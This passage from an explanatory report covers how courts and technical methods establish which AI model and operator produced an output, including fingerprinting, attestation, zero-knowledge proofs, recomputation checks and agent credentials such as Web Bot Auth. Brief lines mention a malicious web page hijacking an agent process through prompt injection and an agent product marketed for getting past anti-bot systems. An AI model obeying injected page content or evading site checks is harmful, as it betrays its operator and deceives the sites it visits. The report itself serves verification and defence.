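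Robert Leonard, a linguist called by the plaintiffs, compared these emails with about 8,200 words that Wright had certainly written. He found twelve "linking features", including "try and", "setup" as a verb and "etc" without a full stop. Leonard concluded that Wright's authorship was the better explanation. Wright's lawyers objected that the case files contained millions of words, that Leonard had picked his features without explaining why, and that he had ignored evidence for other explanations. The judge admitted the testimony in full and left these objections to cross-examination.

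In the same opinion, the judge excluded Wright's handwriting expert, who had compared 26 signatures by eye. His reports didn't show which features he had compared, how he weighed them, or any known error rate. He had also declared one signature not genuine, although Wright testified to having signed it. The court cited no error rate for Leonard's method either, but it seems to have treated him differently because he listed his features, which let the other side challenge them one by one.

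The judge also wrote that Wright had failed to show that Leonard's sample of 8,200 words was too small. Under the 2023 wording of Rule 702, the plaintiffs would have to show that it was large enough, so a judge today might well examine its size more closely.

In the early 1990s, English courts admitted the CUSUM technique, which looked scientific but was unreliable. It charts sentence length against a habit such as the use of very short words, and treats a gap between the two lines as a sign of a second author.

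### The dispute over error rates

Selznick would apply different tests to two kinds of expert. Computational linguists count features and report how often their method is right, so Selznick would have judges hold them to the five Daubert factors. Qualitative linguists, such as Leonard, notice patterns through training and experience. Selznick compares them to fraud examiners, who testify to common signs of fraud without a measured error rate. For qualitative linguists, a judge would ask whether the expert has suitable training, whether anyone besides the method's supporters relies on it, whether the expert outperforms ordinary people, and whether the expert has considered other explanations. Selznick concludes that courts should usually allow both kinds to testify.

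On one of those questions, Selznick acknowledges that there seem to be no studies comparing stylistic linguists with laypeople at identifying authors, and instead cites judges who thought such experts helpful. A judge's acceptance proves little, as the history of CUSUM shows. The proposal could also favour experts who have never measured their error rates, because a linguist who reports a rate of 10% must defend it.

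Carole Chaski, a computational linguist, wants experts to use methods that researchers have tested on texts of known authorship. Selznick quotes Chaski's complaint that a stylistic analysis always leaves room for another that reaches the opposite conclusion. Ainsworth and Juola take a similar position. Lawrence Solan, a scholar of law and language, replies that the more intuitive experts are "not provably less reliable" than those who use algorithms. That is true, since nobody seems to have compared the two groups. But Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show reliability, and a lack of proof that the expert is worse does not meet that requirement.

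Ransom notes and threats are often too short for a computational test, but an intuitive expert may still spot a telling oddity in them. Computational methods also involve judgment, because somebody chooses which features to count. Shim (2022), in *Forensic Linguistics*, challenges an assumption behind both approaches, that each person has an idiolect.

### A model fingerprint in court

Suppose O sues its reseller for selling a cheaper model under M's name, and calls an auditor to testify who has compared the endpoint's answers with M's. A judge could apply the Daubert factors as follows.

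Testing is the easiest factor to satisfy. An auditor can get ten thousand more answers from M in an afternoon, which no linguist could do with Van Wyk's letters, and measure how often the method correctly attributes them to M.

The main methods have also had the outside review that Fitzgerald's lacked. Rival researchers have tested LLMmap on new problems and published the weaknesses they found, including a steep loss of accuracy inside coding harnesses.

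A published error rate applies only to the conditions of the experiment. If O's agent used a long system prompt and the disputed answers came late in long conversations, the auditor should measure errors under those conditions. The test should include models closely related to M, which the reseller might have substituted, and copies of M with permitted quantization, which the test might wrongly flag. The court needs the rates of both false alarms, which hurt the reseller, and misses, which hurt O.

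The weakest point is standards, because researchers have not agreed on how many prompts to send, where to set the threshold or how old the reference answers may be. Tests can also give conflicting results for the same endpoints, as three did in the OpenRouter audit, so a party could run several and report only the result it liked. An auditor can guard against this suspicion by writing down the procedure beforehand and keeping every answer. O should save dated answers from the official service as soon as it suspects the reseller, because nobody can collect them again if the developer has retired or updated M by the time of the trial.

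General acceptance probably depends on how much the auditor claims. The statistics are ordinary, and permutation tests are much older than language models. But the step from "these answers differ" to "this is a different model" is disputable, because a hidden system prompt can also change the answers. In a Frye state, the judge would decide admissibility on general acceptance alone. Simmons's concern about imitation also applies, since a developer can train a cheap model on M's answers.

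A judge who followed *Van Wyk* might allow the auditor to describe the difference and say how often an honest endpoint would show one as large, but not to accuse the reseller of switching models. That could still be enough for O because, as Selznick points out, evidence needn't be unique to one person to be useful. About forty million people have AB-negative blood, but if the police have three suspects and only one of them has it, a stain of that type is strong evidence. Similarly, if the reseller's invoices show that it bought access only to M and one cheaper model, the fingerprint only has to distinguish between those two.

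To win a civil case, O must show that substitution is more likely than not. A flag that multiplies the odds by 32 is enough only if the other evidence already puts the chance of substitution above about 3%.

### Machine output without an expert

In a dispute over $4,800 worth of desks, neither side may want to pay for an expert. An employee might instead testify that an online detector labelled the disputed email machine-written. US evidence rules don't directly address such testimony.

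The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. As Law360 reported in May 2025, the draft would require such evidence to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness's testimony to it would have to. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments. Rule 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process gives accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the committee did not want courts to judge AI evidence by that looser standard.

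The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, and the committee held two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. Other critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence with no human expert to question. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that the current rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth also suggested that the rule should cover "computer-generated conclusions", a narrower term than "machine-generated evidence" that would still clearly include a detector's result or a model match.

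In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for the time being. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) explains that the committee had revised the draft and would study it further, along with the problem of deepfakes. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes plans for an October 2026 symposium on whether either problem needs a new rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

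Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rules instead. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that a witness generally can't testify to what another person told them, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which statements a court should admit. The furniture supplier would then presumably need an exception to use the agent's message as proof that the agent ran on model M.

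## Proving which model produced an answer

An auditor who compares answers can tell O only how unlikely those answers would be if the reseller were honest. Several methods give stronger evidence by having the provider's computer make, with each answer, a record that an outsider can check. They differ in whom the checker must trust, what they cost and how much of the claim "this came from M" they prove.

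### Signed model files

The simplest record covers the model itself. The model's developer signs a hash of the weight files, and anyone who downloads the files can check them against that hash.

A model's weight files are large (about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at 16-bit precision), so developers often hash them with a Merkle tree. They split the data into blocks, hash each block, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Checking one block against the root then takes about as many hashes as the tree has levels, or 18 for 140,000 blocks.

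The check requires reading the files once. The checker has to trust that the developer has protected its signing key, and trust whatever links that key to the developer's name. A valid signature then proves that these are the files the developer released. Even mild quantization changes the hash, so the check catches alterations that tests of the output text miss, but only somebody who has the files can run it. O receives only answers, and its reseller could keep a correctly signed copy of M on disk while serving something else. A signed hash is still useful because the stronger methods link a running computation to it.

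### Attestation, followed through one request

Attestation, the hardware's signed statement about its software, requires a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, in which even the owner of the machine can't read or change the data. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model service this way, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the graphics processor's part. If O's reseller served M from such a machine, a request would go as follows:

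1. The reseller starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in the main processor's protected mode. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the reseller's own operating system never receives. It also measures, meaning hashes, the core of the virtual machine's operating system and the start-up settings.
2. A program in that measured start-up code checks the contents of the disk, which extends the measurement to the rest of the software.
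3. The graphics processor, which does most of the model's arithmetic, starts in its own protected mode and issues a signed report. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the main processor only after the reports check out.
4. The inference program hashes the weights and confirms that they match the hash on record for the name M.
5. The program generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. A hash of the public key goes into the attestation report.
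6. The main processor signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
7. O's software checks the signatures, compares the measurement with the one it expects from the published source code, and confirms that the other end of its connection holds the key named in the report. It then sends the prompt, and the answer returns over the same encrypted connection.

O should also ask for a fresh random number in the report, or the reseller could replay an old one.

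The last step convinces only O, because both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same session keys and O could have written the answer itself. To convince a court, the program would have to use its private key to sign each answer together with a hash of the prompt.

Attestation proves which program and weights the machine loaded. Cai and colleagues write that this shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware maker. Attestation also relies on the inference program, which has to be open source so that somebody can inspect it. The measurement describes the software at launch, so it wouldn't reveal an attacker who exploited a flaw later. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on protected processors, which matter here because the party under suspicion may own the machine.

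The weights can stay secret. For a closed model, the name M stands for a specific hash. O can't compute that hash, but it can confirm that the hash never changes. If the developer updated M without announcing it, O would see a new hash.

### What protected mode costs

Cai and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. With one request at a time, protected mode cut output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64.

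Other measurements on the H100 vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found throughput losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a machine type that Google Cloud rents out. The first token took 22% longer with a 7-billion-parameter model and 28% longer with a 30-billion one. Throughput fell by about 15% and 17%. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed instead of the normal one.

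Software settings probably explain much of the variation. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, because it travels over an encrypted channel. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for every step of text generation, and each step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions together, the slowdown was only 4%. Well-configured services lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, and services with standard settings lost 30% to 40% in some cases. (The two work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds.)

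### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider runs the model and computes a proof, a file that anybody can check without repeating the work or seeing the weights. A valid proof shows that the model with a published commitment produces a given answer from a given prompt. A commitment is a short value, such as a Merkle root, that fixes a large body of data, so the provider can't change the data afterwards but can prove individual facts about it.

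A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the sumcheck protocol proves such a sum without the checker adding it up. For example, the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 can be written as values of a function: f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 4 and f(1,1) = 2. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives all four values and extends f to other points. The provider has committed to f and claims that the four numbers add up to 10.

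1. The provider sends g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 4 + 2x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 14. The provider sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y, and the checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, and computes h(3) = 2. The provider then proves from the commitment that f(5,3) really is 2.

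A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 4 + 3x. This matches the true formula only at x = 0, so a random x almost certainly forces another false statement in step 2, which the check against the commitment exposes in step 3. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real systems draw the random values from an enormous range and usually derive them by hashing the proof so far, so the checker doesn't have to take part while the proof is being made. For parts of the computation that aren't sums, such as the nonlinear functions inside a network, the provider proves that each input and output appear together in a published table.

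Proving takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value in the model's calculations, using exact integer arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. But proving time has fallen fast. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general-purpose system from 2025 needed about 44 minutes per token for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a whole 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor.

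| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.9 | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | Ordinary server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 111 | One H100 |

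Xia and colleagues, who collected the figures for the first four rows, warn against comparing them directly because the systems use different security levels, precision and input lengths. The Attestable figure comes from the vendor's blog, and the last two come from Solberg.

The speeds are also hard to compare because the proofs cover different things. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most probable continuation of a 1,024-token window. It doesn't check random sampling. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices and where the reply stops, so it would show if a provider had cut an answer short. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models.

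Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

An exact proof also needs an exact function, but ordinary inference rounds numbers differently on different machines. Solberg therefore converts the model to integer arithmetic and proves the converted version. On a set of Wikipedia text, the converted Qwen2.5 and the original had the same most probable next word at 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on benchmarks after conversion. The proof is therefore useful only to a customer who accepts the converted model as "M", a decision similar to whether a quantized copy still counts.

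Some researchers save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values and then reveal those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needed 388 seconds. The proof is larger (3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes), and checking one path gives much less assurance than proving the whole computation.

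### Running the model again

If M's weights are public, a checker with the right hardware can run M again. But two runs of M often give different answers. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the chip, the software and the other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that always chose its most probable next word gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. When Cai and colleagues compared commercial services' answers to 100 prompts with answers from their own copies of two open models, none matched exactly.

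*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares numbers computed inside the model. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer and stores them with their positions in a 258-byte code. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer word by word, and compares its values with the provider's.

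A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. *TOPLOC* rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents it compares differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Across different graphics processors and software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Using a different model always produced at least 125 mismatches, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

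Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they set the thresholds using the same measurements, so the true error rates are probably higher. The margin was also small for 8-bit arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models failed to detect small changes such as quantization.

*TOPLOC* shows that the provider ran M over the text, but not that M wrote it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and then pass it through M once to get valid codes. Reading a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it, so this could save money.

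The token test in *DiFR* closes that gap by fixing the random choices. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a number from which both computers generate the same random noise. The model gives every possible next token i a score ℓ(i), the software adds noise g(i) multiplied by the temperature T, which controls how random the choice is, and the token with the highest total wins. The checker repeats this and measures how far the provider's token t\* falls short of its own winner t:

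gap = [ℓ(t) + T·g(t)] − [ℓ(t\*) + T·g(t\*)]

Suppose T is 1, "red" scores 2.0 with noise of 0.1, and "blue" scores 1.5 with noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the checker expects "blue". If the provider wrote "red", the gap is 0.3, which a rounding difference might explain if such gaps were rare, but a gap of 5 would be hard to explain by rounding.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and checker. The evidence comes from comparing the average gap over many tokens with that of honest runs. This detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a 1% false positive rate. Detecting subtler ways to save computing resources, such as storing just the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A variant that compares compressed internal values, as *TOPLOC* does, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization.

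The error rate depends on how much variation the checker accepts as honest. When the researchers accepted runs on two kinds of graphics processor, the test could no longer reliably detect a small change of temperature in one Qwen model, though it could when both sides used the same hardware. One common software package produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit shortcut, so the researchers left it out of the main honest group. A customer would also have to decide whether to accept the package, and a provider that used it could reasonably object if it were excluded.

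The checker must trust its own copy of M and its own calibration, but it doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The token test requires no extra computation from the provider, though the provider must accept a seed and disclose how it samples. The checker can test only a fraction of the answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of them and each check is reliable, 50 random checks will catch it 99.5% of the time. At temperature zero, sampling involves no randomness, so anybody can already spot-check an open model without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could serve M at that setting and a different model at others.

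### Proving where the request went

If M is closed, O depends on M's developer in all three approaches, because O can't obtain the weights and the reseller may not have them either. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified ran on open-source software that can route requests to several companies' models.

*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of the route a request takes. Normally a reseller opens its own encrypted connection to the developer, so it can read and alter everything. In *TrustedARI*, the agent and the reseller act together as one client, and the agent checks the developer's certificate itself. Each holds half of the key that encrypts requests, so they have to build each request together, but the reseller never sees the agent's prompt and the agent never sees the reseller's access key. Only the agent can read the reply. So that the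 reseller can bill it, the agent proves that it has copied the token count correctly from the reply.

This proves that the reply came from the developer's server and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't prove which model ran there, because Li and colleagues assume the developer is honest. They also assume the agent and the reseller follow the protocol. If O is worried only about the reseller, and the joint request names M, this proof is probably enough.

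Setting up a connection took about 7 to 36 seconds, depending on the network, and the agent can then reuse it. Each request needed about 1.3 seconds of computation and 43 megabytes of traffic, and each payment proof took 3.5 seconds. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but the reseller has to cooperate, and a reseller that substitutes models has a strong incentive to refuse.

### What a proof about one answer leaves open

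Suppose O sends the furniture supplier a valid proof that M wrote the text of the order. The proof establishes that M produced those words from a certain prompt, but not that O's harness assembled the prompt honestly. The harness could include the sentence "you are buying for P" even if the agent were working for Q.

The order also results from many model calls. The harness might use M to compare desks and a cheaper model to negotiate, and it might edit M's words before sending them. Wang, Xie and colleagues observe that a claim can be about a model family, a version, an endpoint or the routing of a single request, and that evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Every call could in principle be proved. At Sable's price, proving 50 calls of 4,096 tokens would cost $3.20, a small sum on a $4,800 order, but proving them one after another on a single machine would take about 77 minutes.

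Checking a proof can also expose private information, because the supplier normally needs the prompt, which may contain the highest price P would pay. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the prompt, but the supplier then learns only that M responded to some prompt.

O could also run the harness in a protected virtual machine, so that the measurement covers the program that wrote the order. The supplier could then confirm, for example, that this program calls only M and never edits M's replies. But O would have to let somebody inspect the harness, which it may consider a trade secret. The measurement would still not cover the web pages that the agent read, so even an attested agent is open to prompt injection.

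For closed models, the company that holds the weights must take part. Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main obstacle to attestation, ahead of its cost. Keeping the weights secret is becoming a weaker reason for providers to refuse. Attestation never required publishing the weights, and Anthropic's FlashProve hides them, although its reported tests used Meta's open Llama 4. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing services without exposing their weights, also targets overcharging for tokens, which doesn't show in the answer and which a proof that a particular model ran wouldn't necessarily detect.

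### What is in use

Attestation has the most commercial support. Nvidia has built the protected mode into its H100 and B200 generations, and Google Cloud rents out H100 machines with it. A customer who rents one still has to set up the software measurement, the check of the weights and the signing of answers. In the Google Cloud benchmark, for instance, the testers had switched off Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved start-up software.

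Recomputation has worked in at least one large project. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers around the world. The organizers used *TOPLOC* to check the text those computers generated, at up to 100 times the speed of generation, and paid only for work that passed. Nobody knew which answers they would check, so cheating on any of them was risky. *DiFR* works with an unmodified version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models.

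The proof systems are less developed. Sable's code is free to use, but Solberg intends it for auditors who can handle a file of 100 megabytes or more per answer, and the software that would shrink the proofs is unfinished. *TrustedARI* is a prototype.

If M is an open model, O doesn't have to wait for its reseller to adopt any of this. O could rent a protected machine, run M itself and send the supplier a signed attestation with the order. The supplier could then confirm that the machine holding a certain key was running M, but would still need a way to check that the key belongs to O.

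## Credentials that name an agent and its operator

A signature on the order identifies a key, but the supplier still has to find out whose key it is. Websites have long used weaker ways of recognizing automated visitors, and Meunier and Major (2026) describe their shortcomings in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Any program can copy another program's user-agent string. Some operators publish the network addresses their agents use, but if an operator rents its machines, the cloud company owns those addresses and little ties them to the operator. An agent could agree on a secret with every site it visits, but this is impractical for more than a few sites.

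Their alternative, Web Bot Auth, is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. (Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and Major for Google.)

### One signed request, step by step

Suppose O's agent places the order for the desks on the supplier's website. Beforehand, O has generated a key pair and published the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on O's own web domain. The agent's software signs a short text containing these fields:

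| Field | Value in this request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The supplier's domain | Makes the signature useless at other sites |
| Directory address | O's domain | Shows the site where to find the public key |
| Key identifier | A hash of O's public key | Selects one key if the directory holds several |
| Created and expires | 10:00 and 10:05 | Limits how long anybody can reuse the signature |
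| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Separates these signatures from other uses of the format |

The software adds the signature to the request, with a list of the fields it covers and the address of the directory. The supplier's site then checks it:

1. The site looks for a stored copy of O's directory. If it has none, it fetches the file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from O's domain.
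2. In that directory, it finds the key whose hash matches the key identifier.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request that actually arrived and checks the signature against it.
4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired.
5. It records the request as verified, as invalid if a check failed, or as unverified if it couldn't obtain the key, perhaps because O's server was down.

In step 2, the site has to search only O's directory, not all the keys it has stored. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key on another domain, visit the site once to get the key stored, and then sign a request that gave O's address. The site would find a matching key and attribute the request to O. Since the site would never fetch O's directory, O could not notice or stop the fraud.

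The fields in the table are the minimum, and they don't include the order. Anyone who got hold of the request, for example from a carelessly kept server log, could send the supplier a different order under the same signature until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which is long enough for this. O can prevent it by adding a hash of the order to the signed fields, and the supplier's site can refuse a request and ask for a signature that covers more fields. The draft makes the hash optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a shop that takes orders should probably require it.

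### What a valid signature establishes

The supplier now knows that somebody holding a key published on O's domain signed those fields. According to Meunier and Major, this "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. IETF's *WG Action*, the announcement that created the working group, had set the larger aim of letting bots prove that they belong to a particular company or product. The draft ties a request only to a web address, so an impostor can register a domain one letter different from O's and sign every request with a valid key.

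The supplier does gain a way to recognize a returning customer's agent. If the same domain signed last year's order and the payment arrived, the supplier has some reason to trust this year's order. O can also replace its keys without losing this history, because the site records it under the domain rather than the key.

At a November 2025 meeting, the engineer Jonathan Hoyland objected that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The copycat still couldn't sign anything without the matching private key. The current draft also requires the signed fields to include the directory's address, which an August version only recommended, so a copycat can't take credit for the operator's requests. The operator can also sign the directory itself with each key it lists.

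Theft is a more serious problem, because the draft has no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies O's private key, O can remove the matching public key from its directory, but a site will keep accepting the stolen key until its stored copy of the directory expires. In Meunier and Major's example, that takes a day.

The signature also doesn't support the claim that the agent runs on model M. As *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't even show that a language model took part.

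### What other credentials bind together

Several other credentials connect a key to something a supplier might want to know.

| Credential | Who signs it | What it ties to a key | What the supplier still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The agent's software, for each request | A web address | Which company controls the address |
| Signed agent card | Whoever publishes the card | A description of an agent | Whether the description is accurate |
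| Verifiable credential | An issuer, such as an auditor | Whatever the issuer states about the holder | How carefully the issuer checked |
| Workload credential | The operator's own infrastructure | One running process | Whether to trust that infrastructure |
| Verifiable LEI | An issuer that the foundation GLEIF has authorized | A registered company | Which of the company's programs sent the order |

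Agent cards come from Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced to let agents hand tasks to one another. A card gives an agent's name, its skills and the address where it accepts tasks. A signature on the card reveals any alteration, but as Otsuka and colleagues note, the protocol leaves identity and authorization to other standards. The card also describes the agent that receives tasks. P's agent could read the card of the supplier's sales agent before ordering, but the supplier would learn nothing about P's agent from it.

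Verifiable credentials, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, involve three parties. An issuer signs statements about a holder, the holder keeps the credential, and a relying party checks the issuer's signature when the holder presents the credential. The holder normally also signs a fresh challenge with a key that the credential names, so someone who copies the credential can't use it without that key. The format doesn't restrict what an issuer can state. An issuer could name O as the operator or state that O passed a security audit, so the supplier has to decide which issuers to trust.

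SPIFFE is a standard for workload credentials. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks properties of a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate or token. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature kind of authentication available to agents. An IETF group called WIMSE is extending the idea to processes that span several systems. In July 2026 the group was still revising the format that ties a key to a process and hoped to finish by November, according to IETF notes. These credentials mostly help O find out which of its processes placed the order.

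The verifiable LEI comes closest to naming a company in a way a court would recognize. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. The verifiable version is a signed credential that lets a company prove the code is its own. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that treats such proof as critical to payments by agents.

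O could link these credentials by using the key behind its verifiable LEI to sign a statement naming the web domain where it keeps its directory. The supplier could then trace a signed request to the domain, and from there to a registered company that it could complain to or sue. But the supplier would have to check every link, and each depends on a different organization being careful.

### A program, a running copy and a subagent

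"O's agent" can mean a program or one running copy of it. At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, WIMSE held a joint session with the group responsible for OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to an account. Participants discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan, who attended, writes that engineers haven't always distinguished a program's identity from that of a running copy. Flanagan also asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task.

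Suppose O runs its purchasing agent as 300 processes, and a malicious web page hijacks one of them. If all 300 sign with the same key, the supplier can't block the hijacked process without blocking the rest, so each process needs its own identifier. But a process may last ten minutes, too short for its identifier to build up a reputation, so the supplier also needs a lasting identifier for the program.

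If the agent starts a subagent to arrange delivery and the subagent uses its parent's key, the freight company can't tell the two apart, and O can't withdraw the subagent's access without stopping the parent. The subagent needs its own key and a record of which agent created it. That record is part of the chain of delegated authority, which Web Bot Auth doesn't cover.

A long-lived key can sign short-lived ones, so that every message carries the identities of both the program and the running copy. Meunier and Major mentioned a separate proposal of this kind in their August version. A request can also carry two signatures. In one of their examples, a person's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature covering the agent's. The receiving site can confirm that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorized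 the browser to act for it.

Even giving each process its own key doesn't guarantee that only one process uses that key, because agents are easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the key to particular hardware.

### Two proposals for agent identifiers

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. They compare this to the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which leads to information about that type of aircraft. People dealing with an AI system could use its identifier to find its safety certifications, whom to contact to shut it down, or whom to investigate after an accident. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where a system makes financial transactions or contacts people, and the order for desks involves both. Much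 of this information has to come from the companies that deploy the systems, so the scheme works best for operators who want others to find them.

Booth and colleagues asked more basic questions in NIST's February 2026 concept paper, including whether an agent's identifier should be permanent or last only for one task, whether it should depend on particular hardware, software or organizations, and how anybody would enforce that. The paper lists standards that NIST might build on, including SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM, a system for creating, updating and removing accounts across different services. NIST plans to try them with commercial products in its laboratories and publish a practical guide. The work would cover agents that do office work, security or software development within an organization. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*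 (Galluzzo, 2026).

In an August 2026 post that drew on those comments, NIST said an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. NIST also said people should stop giving agents their passwords, but it expects them to continue unless the safe method is also easy. It considers consumers' agents a harder problem, since a shop has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking for ways to issue agents credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

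### Adoption so far

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six used a Chrome-like user-agent string and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their visits resembled a person's. Six supported Agent2Agent, all of them products for businesses.

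More operators have started signing since then. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among those that publish keys, but notes that few programs can check the signatures yet. The working group adopted the draft only in September 2026, and its details may still change. Many sites will probably rely on the companies that handle their traffic to check signatures, as Cloudflare and Akamai already do.

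Only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, according to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues. Many of the others let agents use people's credentials.

Automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare measurements reported by PPC Land. That figure, which includes search crawlers and simple scripts as well as agents, gives an idea of how much traffic could eventually need identifying.

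### Agents that show no credential

Credentials can't identify an agent that doesn't present one. An agent that runs in the cloud can sign its requests, but Loosemore warns that one working in the customer's own browser or on their phone may look exactly like the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Browser Use markets its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

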